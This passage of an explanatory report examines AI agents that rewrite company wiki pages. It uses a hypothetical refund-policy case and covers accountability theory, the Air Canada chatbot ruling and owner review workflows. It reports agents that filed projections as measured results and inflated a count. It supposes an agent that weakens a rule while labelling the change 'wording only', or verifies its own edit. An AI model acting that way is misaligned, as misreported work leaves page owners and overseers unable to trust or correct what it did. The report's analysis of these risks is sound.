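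Telling an agent to count each source only once can make its answers worse. Shao and colleagues tested a version of this instruction on four recent models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it perfectly even when the reports were independent, so they threw away good evidence they had been weighing almost exactly right, and their answers got worse. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction did harm when the reports were independent and helped when they were copies. The researchers had told the models how closely the reports depended on each other, but an agent reading a wiki usually doesn't have that information, so it can't know whether the instruction will help.

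Medical researchers have long linked papers that come from the same clinical trial. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to group all the reports of a study and treat them as one study. But recording the link may not be enough if an AI does the reviewing. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models gave too much weight to several papers from the same trial, even though they could recognise in a separate task that the papers were related.

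Software could make the count instead. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes tracing each record back to its original sources and treating two records as independent only if both have known origins and share none of them. The supervisor's five pages would then count as one, and any page with no recorded source would add nothing, however confident its wording. This strict standard would leave most pages on many wikis with no support, but it would at least show people which rules need checking.

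### When agents write to a store that other agents read

In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), six agents worked for six rounds on invented scenarios, reading from a shared store and proposing new claims for it. A separate agent then answered questions using only the store. If the store contained a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, this agent repeated the claim 97–99% of the time. This held for all four models tested, including Claude Opus 5.

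The figure is less surprising given that the agent had nothing else to consult. But an office assistant that answers from the company wiki often has little else to consult either.

The researchers also compared rules for deciding which claims to let in:

- Rules that demanded independent sources kept out most false claims, but admitted an even smaller share of the true ones.
- Removing duplicates with a commercial memory product, Mem0, mostly merged new false claims into false ones already in the store. The store became tidier without becoming more accurate.
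- Accepting only fresh claims from sources marked as authoritative, with nothing contradicting them, worked best. The final agent then repeated false claims in 6–9% of answers, compared with 22–47% under the other rules that still let it answer.

That last rule depends on the label being accurate, so it could let through a false claim marked authoritative. The retailer would be safer having someone in finance, rather than Policy Tidier, mark the source of the £500 limit.

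Having another agent review the answer may not help much if the reviewer sees the same material. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents that shared a feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, even when they took a majority vote or when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

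*Beyond Memory* (2026) describes another example, from a wiki that agents maintained for real work. The agents filed projections as though they were measured results and, in one case, inflated a count of answered questions by treating hedged replies as positive evidence. Readers couldn't tell which numbers were real. An audit caught the problem because the wiki included a detailed record of where each experiment's results came from.

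### Amazon's outdated wiki page

In March 2026 Amazon confirmed that one operational incident in its retail business involved an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company was responding to press reports about a run of outages on its shopping website and app, and did not say which outage this was.

Amazon blamed user error, which its systems had allowed to affect more than it should have, and denied that AI was the cause. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw a draft meeting document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and a later version without that reference. Amazon maintains that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

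Both accounts are compatible with the fact that someone acted on bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an old page. The incident shows how a stale page can do harm through an agent's answer, which may leave out the old date or obsolete system name that would have warned a reader. It is not evidence that agent editing damages wikis, because nothing in Amazon's statement suggests that an agent had written or edited the page.

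### Whether agents also repair pages

One could also use Amazon's incident to argue for agent editing, since pages become outdated when nobody updates them. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 356 software projects that flagged possibly outdated references in 23% of them, in the files that tell coding agents how to work. An agent that reads every page each month could find such errors sooner than a busy employee would.

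Agents don't necessarily fix the outdated pages they come across. Mehtiyev and colleagues took three real instructions that had become outdated, including a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. They gave two models bugs to fix, along with the outdated instruction, a corrected one, or none. The agents fixed the bug in nearly all 732 runs, so a manager looking only at results would have seen no problem.

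In the session logs, however, agents used the outdated test command in 78 of the 80 runs that included it. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with that command, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests at all. The agents generally worked around the problem, but none corrected the file, even when they noticed other outdated parts, so the next agent would have to work around the same line.

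The researchers had asked for bug fixes, not better documentation, so an agent explicitly told to maintain pages might do much better. The experiment also measured a benefit from having a correct page. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more steps per run with the outdated command than with the corrected one, an increase of roughly a third. Deleting the line was no better for Sonnet than leaving it wrong, because the agent then had to work out the command itself. For the other two instructions, the researchers detected no difference in effort.

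That is evidence that corrected pages are valuable, but it doesn't show how often agents correct them properly. In the early part of the puzzle experiments, every model did better with its own notes before the notes deteriorated, which is the best sign that agents can improve a shared store by writing to it. Checks before saving can help too. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) describes a system that scores each new fact several times for support in the source material and rejects those that score poorly. The system reduced the number of false facts in agents' memories across four models, but it also lost some true facts that the source only implied.

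Whether a maintenance agent corrects an error or restores it depends largely on what it compares the page with. If Policy Tidier checks the refund rule against the minutes of the finance meeting, it can correct all five pages. But Tom asked it to keep the pages "short and consistent". If Priya restores "the duty manager" on the refund page while the four copies still say "a manager", an agent checking for consistency might well change her page back to match them.

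## Whether the named owner still answers for a rewritten page

Priya remains the refund page's listed owner however often agents rewrite it, so the finance director will probably ask her first to explain the £1,800. Whether that is fair depends on what the retailer means by "owner", which companies seldom specify. It could mean the person who has to correct the page or the person who takes the blame when it is wrong.

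### What it takes to hold someone to account

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, which is anyone entitled to demand an account, such as a manager, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify what they did. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about European Union institutions, but the definition fits a shop's finance department just as well.

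Some theorists would leave consequences out of the definition of accountability. Bovens keeps them, because an actor who risks nothing is only supplying information. The forum need not punish anybody, and the consequences can be informal, such as a damaged reputation, but they have to be possible.

By this standard, even a perfect edit history isn't enough. Published records help a forum do its job, as Bovens notes of open government, but nobody is required to examine them. Policy Tidier doesn't qualify as an accountable actor either, because it has no job or reputation to lose. The retailer's power to rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off is control over a tool.

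Priya may also have to answer to several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, and she could satisfy one but not another. The finance director cares about the £1,800, the store managers want a rule that clerks can apply with a queue waiting, and an auditor might ask only whether somebody with authority approved the change.

### Correcting the page and taking the blame

Blame has stricter conditions than accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's conditions, under which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and their action was faulty. Anyone who meets both conditions should almost always have to account for the harm. But an organisation can also designate someone to account for it because they can explain what happened, hold a certain position or can afford to pay,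 even if they did nothing wrong.

So Priya can owe the finance director an explanation and a corrected page without deserving any blame. The duty to correct the page comes with her role, whoever introduced the error. Clerks need the right rule today, and deciding who was at fault can wait. If the duty depended on fault, everyone involved would have a reason to leave the page alone until that was decided.

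In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias gives the usual philosophical conditions for holding a person responsible for an action: they must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely among alternatives. In practice, a page owner's responsibility for an edit therefore depends on whether she had notice of it, had the authority to refuse or reverse it, and had time to do so before somebody relied on it.

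It is also unclear whether the rewrite caused the loss in the refund case. The customer wasn't entitled to the money, and the stockroom manager approved the refund anyway. The rewrite sent the decision to the wrong person, but it caused the loss only if a duty manager would have refused the refund. If duty managers approve similar claims every week, the retailer has a faulty page and a separate problem with how it checks refunds.

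### Why the nearest name attracts the blame

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that keep people from answering for harm done through computers. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, apply them to machine learning. Each barrier has a counterpart at the retailer.

| Barrier | What it means | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | So many people contribute that nobody clearly caused the harm | Tom made the request, an administrator configured the agent, a vendor supplied the model, and Priya owns the page |
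| "Bugs" | People treat software errors as natural hazards | "These models reword things sometimes" |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine and stop asking what anyone did | "The agent changed it" |
| Ownership without liability | Software companies profit from a product while disclaiming responsibility for it in their terms | The vendor's contract may leave the retailer with the loss |

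Many hands is the barrier that matters most here, because the visible cause of a mishap is often far from the decision that allowed it. The visible cause of the £1,800 refund is a sentence on Priya's page, but an administrator may have made the error possible months earlier by letting Policy Tidier publish policy pages that nobody had read.

The "bugs" excuse gets weaker over time. Cooper and colleagues point out that as tools improve and norms change, an error that once seemed inevitable can come to count as plain negligence. The retailer might reasonably have been surprised when Policy Tidier first softened a rule, but it can't use that defence if it runs the agent again in September with the same instructions and no new checks.

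When people can't identify the cause of an accident, they may blame whoever is closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happens with automated systems. A person with little control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also put up with clogged filters for weeks. The operators' actions did make the accident worse,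 and Elish doesn't claim they were blameless, but coverage that concentrated on them missed the people who had designed the controls and those who had neglected the maintenance.

Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses because of a software error. Patients' reports of pain were the operators' only sign that something was wrong, and the operators did not become the moral crumple zone. This may be partly because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer.

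These are a few well-known accidents chosen to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators get unfair blame. A refund page is also very different from a reactor. The point about timing is still useful. On the first morning, the finance director sees a loss and a page with Priya's name on it. The request, the agent's instructions and the record of who approved what take longer to find, so the retailer should check them before deciding who was at fault for the refund.

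### Whether anybody had enough control

Matthias argues that sometimes nobody is to blame for what a machine does. Normally, the manufacturer's manual specifies how a machine will behave, so the operator can control it and is responsible for how it is used. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is responsible. This doesn't hold for a machine that learns while it operates. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted that, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias calls this a *responsibility gap*, because nobody had enough control over the machine's action to be fairly held responsible for it.

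An office agent usually runs on a model that doesn't retrain itself between jobs, although it may keep notes. But neither Tom nor the vendor could have predicted the exact sentence Policy Tidier would write, so the problem is much the same.

The gap is narrower for documents than for lifts, though. People can foresee that an agent told to tidy forty policies might change a rule in one of them, even if they can't predict the particular sentence. The fault can lie in the earlier decision to publish the results unread. Matthias similarly allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers.

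Another example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Matthias rejects having an expert check each diagnosis, because nobody would need the system if an expert were available. The retailer does have an expert on the refund rule. If Priya had to study every monthly rewrite, the agent might save no time, but she can compare two sentences about who approves refunds in less than a minute.

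Careful people will still miss some errors after reasonable checks. Matthias notes that society shares the cost when an accident is nobody's fault. The retailer can do the same by writing off the £1,800, but somebody still has to correct the page.

### The people inside the company

The reasons for making Priya answer for the page are mostly practical. She knows the rule better than anyone else on the list, and staff can see whom to ask before anything goes wrong. Being answerable also gives her a reason to look after the page, since people who expect questions tend to adjust what they do in advance, but this works only for changes she can see and stop.

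Tom started the run and chose its scope. He knew that he hadn't read the forty pages and that other people owned them, even if he didn't know what a duty manager does. He could have asked those owners first, or tried the agent on two pages. But the retailer gave him a tool that accepts a one-line request and publishes the result, so he might fairly have assumed that somebody had made this safe. If the run was scheduled, the same argument applies to whoever set up the schedule, though it weakens as time passes.

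If someone approved the edit, they were the last person able to stop it, so it is natural to blame them, but Elish gives a reason for caution. In 2015 Tesla proposed having drivers approve the car's lane changes by clicking the turn signal, which would make them responsible for a manoeuvre the car had chosen. How much weight an approver's click on a document should carry depends on what the screen showed and how long they had to read it.

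Whoever configured Policy Tidier had the most control over this *kind* of error. They decided that it could publish without approval, and perhaps wrote the line about preferring general terms to job titles. They made these choices with no customer waiting. They are easy to overlook because the refund page's history doesn't show their decision. However, they may have intended the agent for phone lists and meeting notes, and Tom then pointed it at the policies.

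Bovens describes four ways for a forum to choose among many hands:

- Under *corporate* accountability, the organisation answers as a single body.
- Under *hierarchical* accountability, the person at the top answers to outsiders and then questions the staff below.
- Under *collective* accountability, any member can answer for the whole organisation.
- Under *individual* accountability, each person answers for their own contribution.

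Bovens considers the individual approach the fairest for punishment. He thinks the collective approach is rarely appropriate because it treats a clerk who processed figures like the director who ordered a fraud. Blaming Priya because her name is on the page has the same defect. But the individual approach requires good records, and working out everyone's share of a £1,800 mistake could easily cost more than the mistake did. For a loss that size, the retailer might sensibly correct the page, fix the agent's settings and do nothing more. But it would have to establish what Priya personally did before disciplining her.

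### The company, its vendor and the law

Outsiders don't have to sort any of this out. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket date, even if they had already travelled. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused it.

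Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether the words came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

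Air Canada also couldn't avoid liability by pointing to the correct policy elsewhere on its site. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A clerk who follows the refund page could make the same argument.

Air Canada also treated correcting the error as separate from being liable for it. A year before the ruling, a company representative had admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and told Moffatt that the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the company continued to contest his claim for money.

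A small-claims ruling from one province doesn't settle the law elsewhere, and Air Canada hurt its own case by relying on contract terms without producing them. The ruling also concerns what a company tells its customers. If an agent's rewrite led a clerk to promise a refund that the retailer doesn't offer, arguing that software wrote the page probably wouldn't help the retailer. But in the £1,800 case the retailer overpaid, and no customer was misled. *Moffatt* doesn't address which employee is accountable within the company, and the tribunal didn't need to ask who maintained the chatbot.

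The retailer might try to recover the money from its vendor. Its best argument is that only the vendor or the model's developer can correct a model's tendency to soften rules, and a correction would help every customer. Cooper and colleagues add that a developer may share the blame for a bad result if it released a general-purpose model without properly specifying its intended uses. However, the vendor has never seen the refund page, and the retailer let the agent publish without a check. The contract may decide the matter anyway. Nissenbaum complained about software terms 30 years ago, and a company buying an agent should still read the liability clause assuming that it will bear the loss itself.

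Contract terms settle who pays, but they don't prove the vendor right about who was at fault. When a retailer accepts responsibility for its agent's output in a contract, it does so as a company, so the loss doesn't pass to Priya.

### Four versions of the refund case

The difference between correcting an error and being blamed for it is easiest to see if we vary what Priya knew. In each version below, the agent makes the same June edit and the clerk pays the same refund months later.

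| Version | Who corrects the page | What Priya is to blame for | Who else should answer, and for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya approved the edit | Priya | Accepting a weaker rule, if she could see both sentences | Whoever designed the approval step, if it hid the change |
| Priya got a notification and did nothing | Priya | Leaving the rule in place after a fair chance to reverse it | Tom for the careless request, and whoever let the agent publish first and notify later |
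| Nobody told Priya | Priya, once she learns of it | Nothing, unless she skipped checks that were part of her job | Tom for not telling her, and whoever let the agent publish without telling owners |
| Priya had left the company | Her successor, or her former manager if there isn't one | Nothing | The manager who left the page without an owner, and Tom and the administrator as before |

Priya is most open to blame when she approved the edit. She had notice and authority, and nobody was better placed to see that "a manager" differs from "the duty manager". One could argue that approving a change means accepting all of it, a simple rule that discourages people from approving things they haven't read. Elish's cases suggest looking first at the approval screen. If it showed her the old and new sentences, she is largely to blame. If it offered one button for forty pages and a summary that read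 "wording only", she had little chance of understanding what she approved. She might still be at fault for pressing the button, but less so than if she had knowingly weakened the rule.

If Priya received a notification and did nothing, her responsibility depends mainly on how long she had to act. If the clerk had paid the refund an hour after the edit, it would be unreasonable to blame Priya for not having read her messages. After months, she has had plenty of time, and she becomes responsible for leaving the wrong sentence on the page, though Tom and the administrator remain responsible for how it got there.

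That assumes the notification was useful. A message reading "Policy Tidier updated 40 pages" gives her far less notice than one showing the two sentences. If she could see the change but only an administrator could reverse it, her duty was to report the problem. She was then in a similar position to the operators at Three Mile Island, who knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. People will disagree about whether silence counts as consent. A company can decide that it does, but it has to tell owners beforehand and make allowance for anyone on leave.

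The version in which nobody told Priya matches the history entry for Tom's tidy-up, which listed her as "not notified". In that version she resembles the Therac-25 operators, and blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone. A stricter view is that owners should know what is on their pages, however it got there. That is reasonable if the retailer asked her to check the page every quarter and she missed two checks, but then her fault is missing the checks. Without such a duty, she would have to reread her pages constantly in case somebody's agent had changed them. Once she learns of the edit, she answers for any further time she leaves the weaker rule up.

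If Priya had left before June, no forum at the retailer could question her or impose consequences, so in Bovens's terms she would no longer be accountable to the company. When people leave before anyone sees how their rules worked out, Bovens writes, they leave behind "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Someone has to take over the duty to correct the page, and her former manager is the obvious choice, since assigning the work was that manager's job. Blame is debatable. Under a hierarchical approach, the manager answers for the whole mistake, whereas under an individual one, the manager answers only for failing to assign a new owner, and Tom and the administrator answer for the edit. The individual approach seems fairer, because a new owner whom nobody notified wouldn't have stopped the edit either.

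### What an owner has to be able to do

At many companies, the owner field is probably a formality. The software requires a name, somebody typed Priya's three years ago, and she has forty other pages and a full-time job. If she can't affect the page's content, her name mainly gives people somebody to blame. That is a reason either to give owners real powers or to admit that the name is only a contact detail.

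First, the owner has to be able to see changes to her pages, so the wiki must automatically send her the old and new wording.

Priya also has to be able to refuse a change, either by holding it as a draft until she accepts it or by reversing it afterwards. Reversing a spelling correction later is fine, but the wiki should hold a change to a rule about who can approve payments, because a clerk may act on the new version within minutes. Waiting for her approval will sometimes slow Tom down, and he will need someone else to ask when she is away. A refusal also has to last. Otherwise, Policy Tidier could remove "duty" again every month, and Priya would have to restore it each time.

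So she needs some power to restrict the agent itself. She might exclude the refund page from batch jobs, or mark the approval sentence as one that agents can't change without her consent. If only an administrator can change the settings, the administrator should have to act on her request or agree in writing to take over responsibility for the result.

Finally, she has to be able to hand the page on. Owners change jobs, and some will decide they can't keep up with a page that agents rewrite every month. The new owner should have to accept the transfer, since a person who doesn't know they own a page can't look after it. The transfer should also include any refusals and restrictions, so that the new owner knows why the word "duty" matters. If nobody accepts, the page should go to a manager, and the wiki should display "no current owner" in place of Priya's name, so that a clerk at least has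 a reason to ask someone before paying out £1,800.

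## How owners review and sign off agent edits

Priya's power to refuse an agent's edits is of little use if she never sees them, or sees so many that she stops reading them. The retailer needs a review process she can keep up with and a record of what she meant by each approval.

### The steps of a review

For the refund sentence, a full review would go like this:

1. Policy Tidier submits the new sentence as a proposal, and the live page stays as it is.
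2. The wiki notifies Priya.
3. She compares "need approval from the duty manager" with "should have a manager's approval".
4. She accepts the change, refuses it, or accepts only part of it.
5. The wiki records her decision, what she was vouching for and the exact version she saw.
6. On a set date, or after another edit, the wiki asks her to confirm that the page is still right.

DeveloperHub, which hosts documentation for software products, describes one of the more complete review processes in *AI Agent*. The agent's edits to a page's text take effect only when a person saves them. That person can go through a change line by line and accept or reject individual sections, so Priya could keep a tidier heading but reject "a manager". If somebody edits the page after the agent has read it, the proposal gets a "Changed since" tag, and the reviewer has to drop it or ask the agent to look again.

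Some gaps in this process would matter to the retailer. A new page title has no draft stage and takes effect as soon as someone saves it, and nobody can undo a deletion. The activity log gets one entry per save, so a forty-page tidy-up could appear as a single line. DeveloperHub also keeps each person's conversations with the agent private, so Tom would be reviewing the changes to Priya's page himself, possibly without her knowledge.

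Notion introduced suggested edits, which any collaborator can propose and a teammate can accept or reject (Notion, 2024). By September 2026 its agents could also suggest edits, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Notion agents can now work inside your pages and wait for approval* (2026). The user has to ask the agent to suggest changes, and then approves or rejects them in order.

Guru lets an agent take a card from draft to publication for anyone with permission to publish it. In Confluence, people can ask Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, to shorten a page or change its tone, and Atlassian tells them to watch the edits as they appear. Watching works well for someone improving their own page. Neither feature guarantees that the page's owner will be the one checking the edit, although Guru does ask the person responsible for a card to look at it after someone else changes it.

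### Five hours and twenty minutes a week

Suppose Priya owns all forty pages and agents edit each one twice a week. If she needs four minutes per edit to compare the versions and decide whether to approve it, reviewing takes 40 × 2 × 4 = 320 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes a week. I made up these numbers and the error rates below, and a company can substitute its own.

Over 26 weeks, Priya would receive 2,080 edits. If 2% of them contain an error, that is about 42 errors. (The DELEGATE-52 results can't supply this percentage, because they measure lost content and not the share of edits with a mistake.)

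| How Priya reads | Time per edit | Time per week | Errors caught in 26 weeks | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully, catching 80% | 4 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes | 33 | 8 |
| Skimming, catching 20% | 30 seconds | 40 minutes | 8 | 33 |
| Not at all | None | None | 0 | 42 |

Priya spends about two hours per error caught when she skims agent edits, and just over four when she reads them carefully. Careful reading takes 121 hours longer than skimming and catches 25 more errors, which is nearly five hours for each additional error. The extra time is worthwhile if each of those errors could cost £1,800, but not if most of them are clumsy headings.

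Careful reading is also hard to sustain. On average, Priya would read for 3 hours 20 minutes before coming across one faulty edit. People tend to trust a system that is usually right (automation bias), and agents' faulty edits are often written as fluently as their good ones.

### How carefully people read

Few companies could replace the 80% and 20% with their own figures. Drapeau (2026), writing about AI in drug factories in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (GMP is good manufacturing practice), observes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human work they want to automate.

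Gong and colleagues analysed documentation changes in software projects and found that maintainers accepted about nine in ten of those that were accurately described. The acceptance rate doesn't show how many of the changes maintainers read, or whether they edited the text before accepting it.

Even a precise acceptance rate is a poor measure of how carefully someone reads. Suppose 2% of edits are faulty and Priya never refuses a good one. If she catches 80% of the faulty edits when reading carefully and 20% when skimming, she accepts 98.4% of all edits in the first case and 99.6% in the second. In a week of eighty edits, the difference is about one refusal.

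Some anecdotes describe reviews that lapsed or never happened. When *Verified Pages* (Avinoam, 2024) announced a way to mark Confluence pages as verified, one customer replied that employees had received roughly 100 emails about inactive pages and had started to ignore Confluence's messages.

The US Food and Drug Administration's warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) describes a more serious example. The company, which made homeopathic products, had used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and production records, and had failed to review them properly. Inspectors also found that it had distributed products without first validating its manufacturing process. The company replied that it hadn't known about this requirement because the agent never mentioned it. It had many other problems, including insects in the building, so its case doesn't show what is typical.

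A company can plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch. Drapeau recommends testing whether reviewers notice specific faults, such as a fabricated reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. The retailer could put twenty faulty proposals into Priya's queue over six months, including some that change "must" to "should". The software would block them from publication even if she approved them.

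If Priya catches 16 of the twenty planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between 56% and 94%. If she catches four, it is probably between 6% and 44%. Twenty errors are therefore enough to distinguish careful reading from skimming, but not to measure either precisely. Planting them would raise the share of faulty edits from 2% to about 3%, which might make her slightly more alert. She should know beforehand that the tests exist. A poor score may only mean that her queue is too long.

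### Before publication, afterwards or by sample

Approval before publication protects readers best but delays improvements. If Priya takes two weeks off, 160 edits will be waiting when she returns, and one of them may be a corrected phone number that the shops needed on the first day.

Publishing first and reviewing later keeps pages current but exposes readers to errors. Suppose Priya reviews edits every Friday, and the shops handle two refunds over £500 a day. Even if she caught every error, a faulty edit would stay up for three and a half days on average, long enough to affect about seven refunds.

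Sampling takes much less time. If Priya reads one edit in ten, she spends 32 minutes a week and finds only about three of the 42 errors in six months. That leaves most of the errors in the pages, but it is a reasonable check on the agent. If the vendor switched models and the error rate jumped from 2% to 20%, Priya would have about a 75% chance of finding at least one error in that week's random sample of eight edits, compared with 12% in a normal week. The sample has to include edits that the agent described as minor.

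iFixit, which hosts repair guides, combines immediate publication with approval. Each page can have a threshold of reputation points. Editors above the threshold publish directly, while edits from anyone below it wait for an experienced user to approve them. In the meantime, readers can choose between the latest version, labelled as having unverified edits, and the last verified snapshot.

The retailer could show clerks the last version Priya approved and let anyone open the newer one. Giving an agent a reputation score would be harder, because a good record on phone lists is weak evidence that it will edit payment rules well, and a change of model could make the score out of date.

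### Reducing what the owner has to read

The retailer could rank edits by how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a tenth of them affect a payment limit, a safety step or a rule about who can approve something. Priya would read those eight edits carefully each week, which would take 32 minutes, and sample the rest. If errors are spread evenly, about four of the 42 would be in consequential edits. Even if the ranking missed one consequential edit in ten, she would catch about three of the four errors and save nearly five hours a week.

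The agent's own label isn't enough to decide which edits need the owner's approval, since the agent can describe a changed rule as "wording only" in its edit summary. Requiring approval for every edit to certain pages or passages is more reliable, though it would miss a change on another page to a term they use, such as the definition of "duty manager".

Another remedy is to make the agent submit rewording and changes of substance as two separate proposals. The hardest edit to review is a new limit buried in a page of reworded sentences, and separate proposals would prevent most such edits. Priya only has to check that each reworded rule still requires the same thing, and a second model can do a first pass. Any change of substance that ends up among the rewordings will get less attention, so she should check a sample of the rewordings for such changes too.

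The retailer could also limit how often agents edit. If they edited each page once a fortnight, Priya would have twenty edits to read each week, which would take 80 minutes. At the same 2% error rate, agents would make about ten errors in 26 weeks instead of 42, and careful reading would miss about two. Limiting edits prevents errors, while ranking and separating them only help Priya find errors. It won't achieve much if the agent combines its changes into longer edits, and it doesn't suit pages that need frequent updates. But a refund policy rarely needs rewording twice a week, so limiting edits is probably the remedy to try first.

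The wiki has to enforce such limits itself. DeveloperHub's users can tell its agent to leave a section alone, and the agent will remember this for everyone on the project, but DeveloperHub warns that this is an instruction, not access control. A page lock may not be enough either. Notion's page lock prevents further edits in the app but, according to Notion, doesn't stop software from updating the page through the programming interface (API), which many outside agents use.

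### Whether an agent's edit cancels a "verified" mark

Many wikis let people mark a page as verified to show colleagues that it is current. If an agent then rewrites the page, the mark applies to text that perhaps nobody has checked.

Guru and Coda, another shared-document product, normally remove the verified mark after an edit. Every Guru card has a *verifier*, a person or group responsible for keeping it current. When anyone else edits the card, Guru marks it unverified and asks the verifier to check it. Coda locks a document when somebody verifies it. If a person unlocks and edits it, Coda changes the status to "Verification Requested" and notifies the owner.

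Notion and Confluence appear to keep a page's verification mark after an edit. Notion's *Wikis & verified pages* describes verification as ending when it expires or somebody removes it, and doesn't mention edits. An owner can also verify a page indefinitely, so the mark could survive any number of rewrites. Notion's *Verify knowledge your teammates can trust* says verified pages are more visible in search and in the AI's answers, so staff might be more likely to see an agent's faulty rewrite if the page was already verified.

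Confluence offers an automation that finds inactive verified pages, removes the "verified" mark and emails the owner. But an agent that tidies the refund page every month could make it look active, and Priya might never get the email. Only page owners and administrators can set or remove that mark. Atlassian's *New agents in Confluence* lists setting a page's status as something agents can do, so an agent working for an owner may be able to verify its own edit. The retailer should test this before relying on the mark.

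Guru's rule also has exceptions, since it covers only edits by people other than the verifier. Guru's agents act with the permissions of whoever is using them, so if Priya's own agent rewrites a card, the edit may count as hers and leave the mark in place. This is unclear from Guru's instructions.

Administrators can also bypass the verification rule. In *Is there a way for users to suspend verification requests*, a customer posting as dillon described creating an access token for a card's verifier and submitting edits with it. According to the reply, Guru had built a separate API route for administrators who need to update hundreds of cards without making them unverified. An agent that used either method could weaken the refund rule and leave the card verified.

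A Guru card can become verified without anyone reading it. Jennyvine, in *Changing the verifier into myself automatically verifies an unverified card*, reported taking over as verifier of more than 30 unverified cards and finding that Guru had marked them all as verified.

Guru's agents can verify cards too, and those built after January 2026 do so by default. They review cards daily under rules that a company can change. In one of Guru's examples, an agent verifies content that received at least five thumbs-up in the past month. But clerks might well give a thumbs-up to a rule that lets any manager approve a refund, because it shortens the queue, even if the finance department never agreed to it.

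A card could therefore lose its mark when an agent rewrites it, and another agent could restore the mark before Priya had looked at the card. Guru still holds the human verifier accountable, logs the reasons for each decision and lets people override it. However, it sends summaries of these reviews to the agent's owners, who may not include the card's verifier. It also can't undo a whole run at once, so somebody would have to find and correct the affected cards.

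### What a sign-off asserts

A sign-off is more useful if the person giving it states what they are vouching for, because a check mark may mean that Priya compared every sentence or only that somebody took over her cards.

The Linux kernel documentation forbids AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, because only a person can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement about where the code came from and the contributor's right to submit it. The person submitting an agent's work has to review all of it, make sure it meets the licence requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution.

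In the kernel's process, the person who submits a change signs it off, so on the wiki Tom would sign. His sign-off would confirm that he had read what Policy Tidier wrote before sending it to Priya. That alone would discourage him from submitting forty unread pages. Priya's approval would be a separate statement.

The kernel's rules for finding bugs also require an agent to disclose anything it couldn't build or test. Policy Tidier could do the same by attaching a note such as "Could not open the finance minutes" to its proposal. The note would show Priya where to look first, though it wouldn't count as a sign-off.

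US rules for drug makers and other regulated companies distinguish several kinds of signature. Under 21 CFR Part 11, which appears in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), a signed electronic record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". On the refund page, those four meanings might work like this:

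| Meaning | Statement | Who could sign |
|---|---|---|
| Review | "I compared versions 14 and 15 and found no unintended change." | Priya |
| Approval | "Version 15 can take effect." | Priya, or the finance director if the limit changes |
| Responsibility | "I will answer questions about this rule and correct it if it is wrong." | Priya |
| Authorship | "I wrote this sentence." | Nobody, if the agent wrote it |

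Separating these statements prevents people from vouching for more than they checked. The finance director can approve a £500 limit without reviewing the grammar, and Priya can accept responsibility for a page after checking only some of its edits, provided the record shows that she checked only a sample.

Part 11 also requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record when people create, change or delete records. A new entry must not obscure an earlier one. The retailer would have to keep Priya's original sentence readable in the history and prevent agents from deleting it.

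### The European drafts

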